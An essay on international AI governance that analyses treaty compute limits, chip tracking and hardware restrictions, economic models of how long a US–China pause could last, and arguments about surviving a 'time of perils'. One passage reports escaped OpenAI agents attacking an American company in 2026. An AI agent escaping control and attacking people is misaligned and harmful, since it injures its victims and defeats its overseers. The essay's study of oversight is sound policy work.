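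Smuggled chips could supply a secret project. The drafters estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, despite American export controls. If the true figure was 100,000 and the authorities later found 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days. In a year they could perform about 3.1 × 10^25, roughly ten times what was needed to train DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to train a dangerous model. The hidden chips would wear out, so the danger from them would eventually fall if governments kept control of new production.

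Distributed training lets separate data centres work on the same model, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to make smaller sites matter more. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on satellites to find large buildings. This is more reliable for new chips than for those that smugglers have already sold.

Better algorithms would weaken every numerical limit. The draft uses an estimate close to Carlsmith's, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the legal maximum would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. The 16-chip limit would then have to fall below one chip to provide the same protection. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary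 progress.

The treaty's rules make it difficult to keep its limits up to date. The head of its technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The drafters value requiring both countries' approval because it prevents either one from weakening the treaty alone, but it also lets either one block attempts to strengthen it.

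Another gap is that the treaty lets people keep running existing models. The drafters allowed this because, in August 2025, these models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, inspectors would also have to know what finished models were being used for. The drafters think this would be much harder than detecting a training run and might become impossible as models improve.

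### Deciding what counts as AI

The draft treaty has to define AI broadly enough to cover methods nobody has invented yet. The drafters admit that their definition may be too broad and would need to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers. A definition limited to current machine learning would be clearer, but it would encourage researchers to look for dangerous methods outside it. The drafters also found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the treaty measures the total computing power of a cluster.

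The limits on research are even harder to define. Suppose a medical team finds a way to train a cancer-detection model on a tenth of the usual data. The treaty encourages medical applications, but the same method might make a general-purpose model much cheaper to train. The team might not know whether its discovery was legal until after making it. The drafters would let the technical body decide such cases and revise the categories as technology changed. That would make the rules more flexible but harder to predict, and governments could argue over each revision.

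Other arms control treaties have worked with imperfect limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That limit didn't separate safe explosions from dangerous ones, but it gave them something to measure. A limit on computation works in the same way, except that the danger of a fixed amount of computation, unlike that of a 150-kiloton bomb, can triple every few years as people find better ways to use it.

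### Inspections or restrictions inside the chips

Governments could also build restrictions into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, considers attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could help inspectors by reporting what the chip was doing, or it could block forbidden work. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from several governments, so no country could lift the restrictions on its own.

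Automatic restrictions on chips could make it harder for a government to respond to cheating, even though they sound more dependable than a promise that governments can break. If one government secretly found a way to disable the restrictions, its rival would still have restricted chips and might need a long time to unlock them. Under an agreement that relied on inspections, the rival could respond at once.

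Aarne and Petrie express this as a condition for stability. Let *V* be the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* the chance that the first country to defect wins. They give both defeat and catastrophe a value of zero. Defection doesn't pay when

*V*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a party gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is more than about 74%. The threshold falls to about 56% if winning is worth twice as much. Quick detection keeps the defector's chance close to 50%, but a secret way around chip restrictions could raise it well above either threshold.

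This supports inspections, but not conclusively, because if an agreement based on them collapses, both countries still have data centres full of unrestricted chips and could begin a fast, dangerous race. Restrictions built into the chips would be safer if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, although Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present. They also acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes defection more tempting than it is in their model.

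Chip restrictions also raise the problem of definition, because an engineer would have to write a program that recognised dangerous computation. The results of a harmless-looking calculation might still help someone do harm. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect even restricted chips to need some inspections.

The hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely and reliably isn't ready, and the MIRI drafters expect it to take another two to five years to develop. Their treaty relies on inspectors for now, but they mention the option of kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. These would make the treaty harder to leave, though a government might fear that its rival would use them for another purpose.

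### Who would hold the power?

A treaty raises the same worry about tyranny as Bostrom's surveillance system. Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is less dangerous because the regulator doesn't need to own the technology. The American aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft without building them. No equally neutral authority exists between great powers, so he fears that international restraint could lead to a single joint AI project or to one country enforcing the rules through military dominance. MIRI suggests a global project as a condition for ending the ban, which shows how a treaty might lead to a joint project.

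The drafters reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built superintelligence and managed to control it, they think perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give governments time to prevent that. The drafters also limit the use of force by forbidding annexation and requiring a review of every attack.

These are sensible safeguards, but they depend heavily on the two governments that would be most able to abuse the treaty. The council would review attacks, and each member would have a veto. The United States or China could therefore bomb a data centre in a smaller country and block any finding that the attack was unjustified. A larger council or an independent court would protect small countries better, but would probably make both great powers less willing to join.

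A treaty may also disadvantage democracies. The drafters accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI. Carlsmith thinks some advocates of a pause have been too reluctant to discuss this disadvantage. A treaty that kept every country at its current level would avoid some of it, but sharing secrets to approve new models would help whichever countries were behind.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

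The drafters wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, so they outline a path that starts with small commitments. The two governments might begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate binding limits later.

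The United States and China have taken a few early steps. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

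A dialogue and an incident channel fall far short of a treaty that would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Four days after the announcement, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Talks could still influence what each government believes about the danger and its rival's intentions, the beliefs that matter most in Carlsmith's example. The incident channel could be useful even if both countries keep racing. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked an American company in July 2026. If a similar group broke into Chinese government systems, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered the attack.

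## How long a pause can last while computing power grows

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a pause could last if two rival countries stopped improving their AI but kept building data centres. A country that cheated in the third year would have far more computing power to use than if it had cheated at the start. He presents the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause.

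### Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a detailed story because its six authors think most AI policies stop looking workable when someone tries to describe how they would succeed. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

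In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race that would otherwise have produced superintelligence in 2030. Development continues slowly until 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. The two governments then pause development for five years and let it restart in 2040.

During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Governments would also register and inspect chip factories and chip buyers, keep a public record of training runs and let either side halt the chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The rules would exempt phones and laptops, whose small chips are a poor substitute for AI chips. The largest decentralised training run so far was only about 0.1% of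 the scale of a leading model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed sites.

Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A would make all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. It also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which countries deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable to attack. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, replies that vulnerable data centres could encourage a first strike. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack give a government time to think, but a government that expected to lose its data centres would feel pressure to act before losing them.

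The plan's authors reject a permanent pause. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan, they expect one to collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. They also think a longer pause makes it more likely that somebody secretly builds superintelligence, a worry that also applies to a five-year pause.

### How a follower catches up

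Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. He measures capability on a scale from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from one end to the other.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which is called *diffusion*. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress "largely piggybacks" on American progress. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept close partly through "distillation attacks", in which they train their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim, but copying of some kind clearly helps a follower.

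Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy, and slows as the gap closes. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests. In a simple version of the model, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

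Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower initially gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. It catches up in 12 months, rather than the six it would take at that initial rate, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 50 points, diffusion adds only about 6.6 points a month, and near the end almost all of the follower's gains come from its own research.

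Gan calculated the rate of diffusion from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower about six months behind would need roughly a year to catch a halted leader. He did not measure it directly. In his full model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

### The shrinking response window

In a mutual pause, both countries stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. He assumes research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power makes it twice as fast. After two years, each country has 16 times its original computing power and could do capability research four times as fast.

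A follower that started cheating on the first day would catch the halted leader in 12 months. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.61 months, and if it waited two years, 5.74 months. The two-year wait cuts the time to about half, not to a quarter, because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not diffusion.

An inspection system that was fast enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow. If inspectors took ten months to discover a secret programme that began at the start, the leader would still have two months before the follower overtook it. If the programme began a year later, the same inspectors would discover it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader. This would happen even if neither country had broken any rule during that first year and the visible gap between them had not changed.

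The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own research. Gan's main example sets the restart time to zero, which is generous. A restart time of one month ends the agreement about four months earlier.

### When deterrence costs more than it is worth

As the window shrinks, inspectors must find secret programmes faster to keep the 32% chance of timely detection that deters cheating in Gan's model. If they discover a secret programme at a steady monthly rate m, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires mw to be about 0.383. Inspectors can therefore take 31 months on average to find a programme when the window is 12 months, but only about 15 months when it is 5.74 months.

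Both countries must also be willing to pay for the inspections. Gan sets each country's benefit from pausing instead of racing at 1.5 and the cost of monitoring at 27m, so neither will pay if m exceeds 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Benefit left over |
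|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months by month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay them. Even before then, the agreement is only one possible outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

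The pause can last longer if cooperation becomes more valuable. Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during cooperation would fall by about a third if the follower also promised to match the leader's safety research and inspectors could check that it did. Each country would then gain more from the pause and less from cheating, so the two could tolerate a window as short as 5.44 months, and the pause would last until month 25.5.

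Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, keeping the agreement going until month 31.8. Anyone who started cheating then would have too little time to overtake the leader before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of almost 14 months. They do not have that even on the first day, so no agreement begins.

### Could it last five years?

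Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Planning for a longer pause does not postpone the date when the agreement stops being worthwhile. Gan tried a 72-month pause in a version of the model where AI develops more slowly, and the date stayed at month 19.1.

His equations suggest that if monitoring cost half as much as in his main example, a 60-month pause would stop being worthwhile around month 36 or 37. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in that example for the pause to stay worthwhile almost to the end.

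That may be achievable, because Gan had no data on the cost of monitoring and chose an illustrative figure, which uses up more than half of the benefit of cooperation on the first day of his pause. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks monitoring might add only 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a data centre. The two figures do not cover quite the same thing, because watching a declared data centre is easier than searching a large country for an undeclared one.

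The monitoring tools are also unfinished. Astral Codex Ten expects them to take only one or two years, while the MIRI drafters expect two to five. As a first step, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies report how much of their computing power goes to capability research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. A pause that begins in 2035 would leave time to find out what such audits cost.

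Plan A's openness creates another difficulty, because by 2035 published research might have let China catch up completely, and the United States would then have no lead to give it warning of danger. In Gan's model, if two equal countries pause, whichever one cheats is immediately ahead, so an agreement can work only if the cheater needs a substantial lead to do anything decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. If the cheater needs a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it needs an 18-month lead, until month 22.8.

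Openness might still be worthwhile if it made cheating much easier to detect. Cheaper monitoring matters most when countries are closely matched. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, which is also an earlier stage than Plan A's. Plan A's pause begins near the top of Gan's scale, where he assumes that research goes ten times as fast with the same chips. Under Plan A, a cheat might therefore catch up much sooner than Gan's dates suggest.

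### How far to trust the dates

The model comes from a preprint by one economist, Gan, who calls its numbers illustrative. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all the output. The dates are not forecasts, and small changes in his assumptions shift some of them a great deal.

One such assumption is that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. But the leader's computing power grows too, so if a leader could do something decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the follower's window would also shrink, and the agreement would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. It would end at month 10.8 if the leader expected a race to give it 55% of the control over the future instead of half, because the follower would then gain less from cooperating.

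The result also depends on why a lead is worth having. Gan assumes the follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the halted leader. In his simulation, however, the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Cheating would therefore gain the follower little if only finishing first mattered, but it would gain more if a temporary lead let it do lasting harm, for instance by disabling the leader's data centres.

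The leader must also be willing to restart when it catches the follower cheating. In Gan's main example, the governments think a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and restarting is worth that risk. In his simulation, however, the risk is 80%. A leader who believed that would rather let the follower cheat than join a race, so the threat to restart would not deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible again, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. When Gan assumes much less dangerous AI, with a 28% risk from racing, the pause is worth so little to the governments that they stop paying for it almost immediately.

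The exact figure of 18.9 months therefore deserves little weight, but the basic mechanism is much harder to dismiss. As long as a cheat's research speeds up during the pause and the halted leader stays where it is, the time the cheat needs to catch up must fall.

### What if chip production stops too?

The obvious remedy is to stop both countries from accumulating chips. If computing power doubled every three months, Gan's agreement would end at month 10.9. He does not report a case with no growth, but by his equations the catch-up time would then stay at about 15 months throughout the pause. Even a cap imposed a year into the pause would hold the catch-up time at about ten months, long enough to keep the agreement worthwhile.

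That only works if algorithms stop improving as well. Suppose the number of chips is fixed but algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate used in MIRI's draft treaty. If greater efficiency has the same effect as more chips, the window falls to 6.89 months at around month 25, and the cap would have gained about six months. This supports the limits on research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

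A complete cap may be unnecessary if inspectors can control where new chips go, because how long a pause can last depends on the computing power that a cheat can use. If every new chip goes from an inspected factory to an audited data centre, a secret project has to rely on older chips that governments failed to trace, and that stock should not double every six months. Even a small hidden stock could matter, though. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power, and it still catches up in a year because it copies the rest. Astral Codex Ten's estimate leaves 1.5% of existing chips untraced. The two percentages are shares of different totals, so the comparison is only suggestive.

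Keeping track of chips would not help against a government that expelled the inspectors and seized the data centres on its territory, because it would then have all the computing power it had accumulated. To address this, Plan A would let either side halt the chips, or destroy them if that fails. A cap would be safer because the chips above it would not exist.

Stopping chip production would also be expensive. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project expects the average person's real wealth to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with "severe limits" on AI progress and robot production. That forecast is extremely optimistic, but a government that believed even a small part of it would be reluctant to stop making chips.

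### The overhang

People who oppose a pause often argue that developers would accumulate chips they could not use for research, and could then use them all at once when the pause ended. This unused capacity is called an *overhang*, and it could make progress after the pause much faster than if nobody had paused.

In Gan's model, after a 36-month pause, the leader has 64 times its original computing power and can do research eight times as fast. Development that would have taken 18 months without a pause then takes 3.6 months. If computing power kept doubling for 60 months, the same development would take about one month. Safety researchers would have very little time to study each new system before the next one arrived.

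The best reply is that the jump depends on how the pause ends. Governments that can enforce a ban on training can also lift it gradually. After 36 months, they could first limit developers to one sixty-fourth of the computing power available for research, which would restart progress at roughly its original speed. They could then raise the limit as each new model passed its safety tests. A cap on chip production would prevent much of the overhang from forming. Even without a cap, companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models. Gan excludes that possibility by fixing the growth of computing power in advance.

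This is a convincing answer for a pause that ends as planned, but not for one that collapses. If the agreement broke down at month 18.9, each country would have about nine times its original computing power and no inspectors to limit its use. The leader could finish the 18 months of development in a little over eight months. Growth in computing power would have helped break the agreement and then made the race that followed more dangerous.

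Even if a pause collapsed, researchers would keep what they had learned about safety. In Gan's calibration, a year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. This is why he finds an 80% chance of catastrophe if the countries race from the start but only 2.3% if they complete a 36-month pause, even though they restart rapidly afterward. Both estimates assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the chance of catastrophe is 79% with a 24-month pause and 99% with an immediate race.

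## Why the danger may have to be lived through

In Gan's model a pause lasts only a limited time, and the authors of Plan A do not expect a permanent one to hold. Writers who share these doubts often conclude that the world cannot avoid a dangerous period and should prepare to get through it. Their argument has four steps:

1. People's power to destroy has outgrown their safeguards.
2. A ban on the most destructive technologies cannot hold for ever.
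3. A stable arrangement will be possible later.
4. So the world has to survive the period in between.

If this is right, the world is in serious danger but can still escape it. The argument depends as much on hope for a stable arrangement later as on doubt about bans, because if no such arrangement is possible, surviving the next century only postpones the catastrophe.

### From Sagan to Ord

The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined many planets where intelligent beings discover the laws of nature and almost immediately acquire the means to destroy themselves. Not all of them survive. Sagan blamed a lack of wisdom more than too much technology, and he did not think that bans were hopeless. He wrote that the survivors "place limits on what may and what must not be done", in a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes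 in *High risk, low reward*. The doubt about bans comes from other writers, such as Drexler.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent everything that later generations might have done. In 2011 he wrote that humanity is living through the "hinge of history" and will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely for the next few centuries.

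In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He called the goal *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.

Keeping the risk of catastrophe low is the hard part, because even a small constant risk adds up over time. At 1% a century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. If the risk is instead 10% this century but halves every century after that, humanity has about an 81% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. A safe future therefore requires the risk to keep falling.

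### How long does a ban have to last?

A ban with the same chance of failing every year will eventually fail. If that chance is 3%, the ban has a 54% chance of lasting 20 years and a 5% chance of lasting a century. Nobody knows the real rate for any important ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, but that does not rule out a high failure rate, because a treaty with a 5% yearly chance of collapse would last that long about one time in 18. The rate could also fall over time as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the ban.

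A ban needs to last only until the stable arrangement is ready. Whether it can last that long depends on how long the preparation takes and whether people can prepare while the ban is in force. Drexler thought that nobody could build his shields without developing nanotechnology.

Anyone who makes this argument also has to explain why a later arrangement would last when a ban would not, since governments that cannot keep to a ban for ever may not keep to its replacement either. Something would have to change in the meantime, such as the development of a defence that works whether or not everyone cooperates.

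### State risk and step risk

Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, the longer the world goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely a large one is to hit it. A *step risk* arises once, when people make a particular change. Building the first superintelligence would carry a step risk, but it might also end some state risks if the new system could help people prevent wars and pandemics.

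Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that success would end every other existential risk. Building it now gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. If the world waits 20 years, safety research cuts that risk to 6%, but other dangers carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year in the meantime. The chance of survival is then 0.998^20 × 0.94, or 90.3%, so waiting is slightly better.

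Now suppose the ban that makes waiting possible has a 3% chance of breaking each year, and that when it breaks, developers race to take the step, with a 15% risk. The chance of survival then falls to about 87%, and acting now is better than waiting. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| If the world plans to wait 20 years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| The ban cannot break | 90.3% |
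| The ban has a 1% chance of breaking each year | 89.0% |
| The ban has a 3% chance of breaking each year | 87.2% |
| 3% chance, but there are no other dangers | 89.9% |
| 3% chance, but a hasty step is as risky as acting now (10%) | 89.4% |
| 3% chance, but a hasty step is as safe as a planned one (6%) | 91.2% |
| 3% chance, but a planned step carries no risk at all | 90.3% |

The danger of a hasty step after the ban breaks matters most. With a 3% chance of breaking, waiting beats acting now only if that step carries a risk below about 8.7%. If the risk were still 15%, even perfect safety research would barely make the wait worthwhile, because the ban breaks nearly half the time. Gan's model gives reasons to expect either a low or a high risk, since a collapsed pause leaves developers with better safety research but also more chips.

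Waiting looks much better if the initial danger is greater. Suppose the risk is 50% now and 30% after 20 years, and that developing the technology hastily after a ban breaks still carries a 50% risk. Even with a 3% yearly chance that the ban breaks, waiting raises survival from 50% to about 59%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone can therefore rationally support a fragile ban that a more optimistic person would reject.

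Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, studied the same trade-off but left out the possibility that a ban is broken. It is best to act once waiting no longer raises the chance of success faster than other dangers lower the chance of surviving the wait. In the example, the chance of success grows from 90% to 94% in 20 years, or about 0.22% a year, while other dangers lower the chance of survival by 0.2% a year, so waiting has only a small advantage. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish developers who valued their own survival would accept even larger risks.

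### Whose survival counts?

In 2014 Bostrom thought the risks that build up while we wait (state risks) were low compared with the one-time risk of the transition to AI (step risk), according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his book. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the people who die during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

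Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, which corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate, a person has only about a 61% chance of surviving a 20-year wait. In the worked example, waiting lowers that person's chance of getting past the step from 90% to 57%, even if the ban cannot break.

Bostrom then assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is this high largely because of the assumed health gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

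Waiting for more safety research changes the answer. Let p be the risk of launching now and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ and m₁ be people's yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that is negative. Suppose the risk today is 50%. If research reduces it by 1% a year, the formula recommends launching immediately, because waiting achieves too little. If research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, and if it reduces it by 50% a year, about four. The middle case is less cautious than it sounds, since the risk at launch would still be almost 19%.

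Some of his later versions allow for people who value the near future more or who dislike gambling with their lives. These people usually prefer a longer delay, though most of the recommended delays are still modest.

Few people would want governments to accept such odds. The model counts only people already alive, so it gives no weight to the billions of future lives that extinction could prevent. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this is the correct stance. He had shown in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay reduces existential risk. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed in many cases, but it also shows that this conclusion depends heavily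 on leaving out future people.

Bostrom's advice about when to pause depends less on that choice. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. Progress might be very rapid for the first weeks or months and fairly rapid for the next year, before the easy problems run out. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because a pause of a few months or years would achieve more at that stage than it would earlier.

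He would also let test results decide the length of the pause. In one version of his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a safety test 20% of the time. Such tests would quickly reveal an 80% risk but would hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are still better than a fixed date if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

### When a pause becomes permanent

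A pause could fail by lasting too long as well as by collapsing. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become what he calls a "permaban". People often keep postponing things they sincerely intend to do because they value immediate comfort so highly, like a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer.

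Delay could continue indefinitely even if nobody were inconsistent. Suppose the decision always belongs to healthy middle-aged people, who can wait 20 years and choose to. After 20 years, another group of healthy middle-aged people is in charge and makes the same choice. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

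The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. If a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it would be harder to end if it resulted from a campaign that stigmatised superintelligence. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

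A particular ban cannot both collapse soon and last for ever, so anyone assessing it has to assign a probability to each outcome. But the two risks are connected, because the measures that make a ban harder to break, such as strict inspection and broad agreement, also make it harder to end. An agreement that lapsed unless members renewed it would be less likely to become permanent, but it would also give each member a regular chance to leave.

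The harm of a permanent ban depends on how much danger remains under it. If other risks total 0.2% a year and superintelligence would end them, waiting about 31 years would be as dangerous as taking the 6% step risk in the worked example. However, a ban on superintelligence would still allow progress in medicine, disease detection and other protective technology, so those risks might fall even without superintelligence.

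### Can growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study whether the risk would fall by itself as the world became richer. They begin with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through a fixed sequence of technology levels, some more dangerous than others. Moving through them faster reduces the total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level.

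Suppose a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.4% a year and leads to permanent safety. If the stage lasts 50 years, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving it, and if it lasts 25 years, about 90%. If technology stops advancing during this stage, the risk continues until catastrophe strikes. Returning to an earlier level of technology wouldn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world sent back to 1924 would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

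This simple model gives no reason to expect a safe stage. Their fuller model does so by letting society buy safety. Each year a planner decides what share x of potential consumption people may enjoy, and gives up the rest to reduce risk. With A for the level of technology, the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where δ̄, α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that became twice as rich could therefore keep its old standard of living, spend the rest on safety and halve its risk.

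That is possible only if β is greater than α. The value of extra consumption must also fall quickly enough as people consume more. The model measures how quickly it falls with a number γ, which must be greater than 1. If γ is 1.5, for example, doubling someone's consumption reduces the value of a little more to about 35% of what it was. When γ is above 1, people who already have plenty will give up a growing share of their consumption to protect their lives.

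When both conditions hold, the risk first rises, because people are poor and put consumption ahead of safety, and then falls as they spend more on safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about inequality. It is an economic reason to expect a time of perils. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

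The simulated escape is slow and expensive. With these values, the equations imply that the risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Potential consumption grows by 2% a year, but the share that people are allowed to consume shrinks by 1.2% a year. After a century, they would be giving up roughly 70% of what they could consume.

Faster growth does not reliably reduce step risks. If each new discovery carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, making the same discoveries faster leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping before the most dangerous ones reduces it. If making discoveries quickly is itself more dangerous, faster growth can increase the total. The newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), combines state and step risks and finds that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high.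 A passage from that version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that the safest rate can be finite but remains above zero as long as any state risk exists.

These results concern technology as a whole, so they are not an argument against banning one dangerous part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include bans on risky production among the sacrifices that reduce x. In their model, growth makes the world safer partly because richer societies adopt stricter rules and keep them.

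But the model has a single planner, so it leaves out the rivalry that makes bans unstable. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can make countries develop dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Wealth can help a government pay for inspectors, but a rich government may still not know what its rival is doing.

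### Why would the danger end?

Thorstad argues that people who believe we are in a time of perils need a much better reason to expect it to end. They think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Technology will become even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will keep rising.

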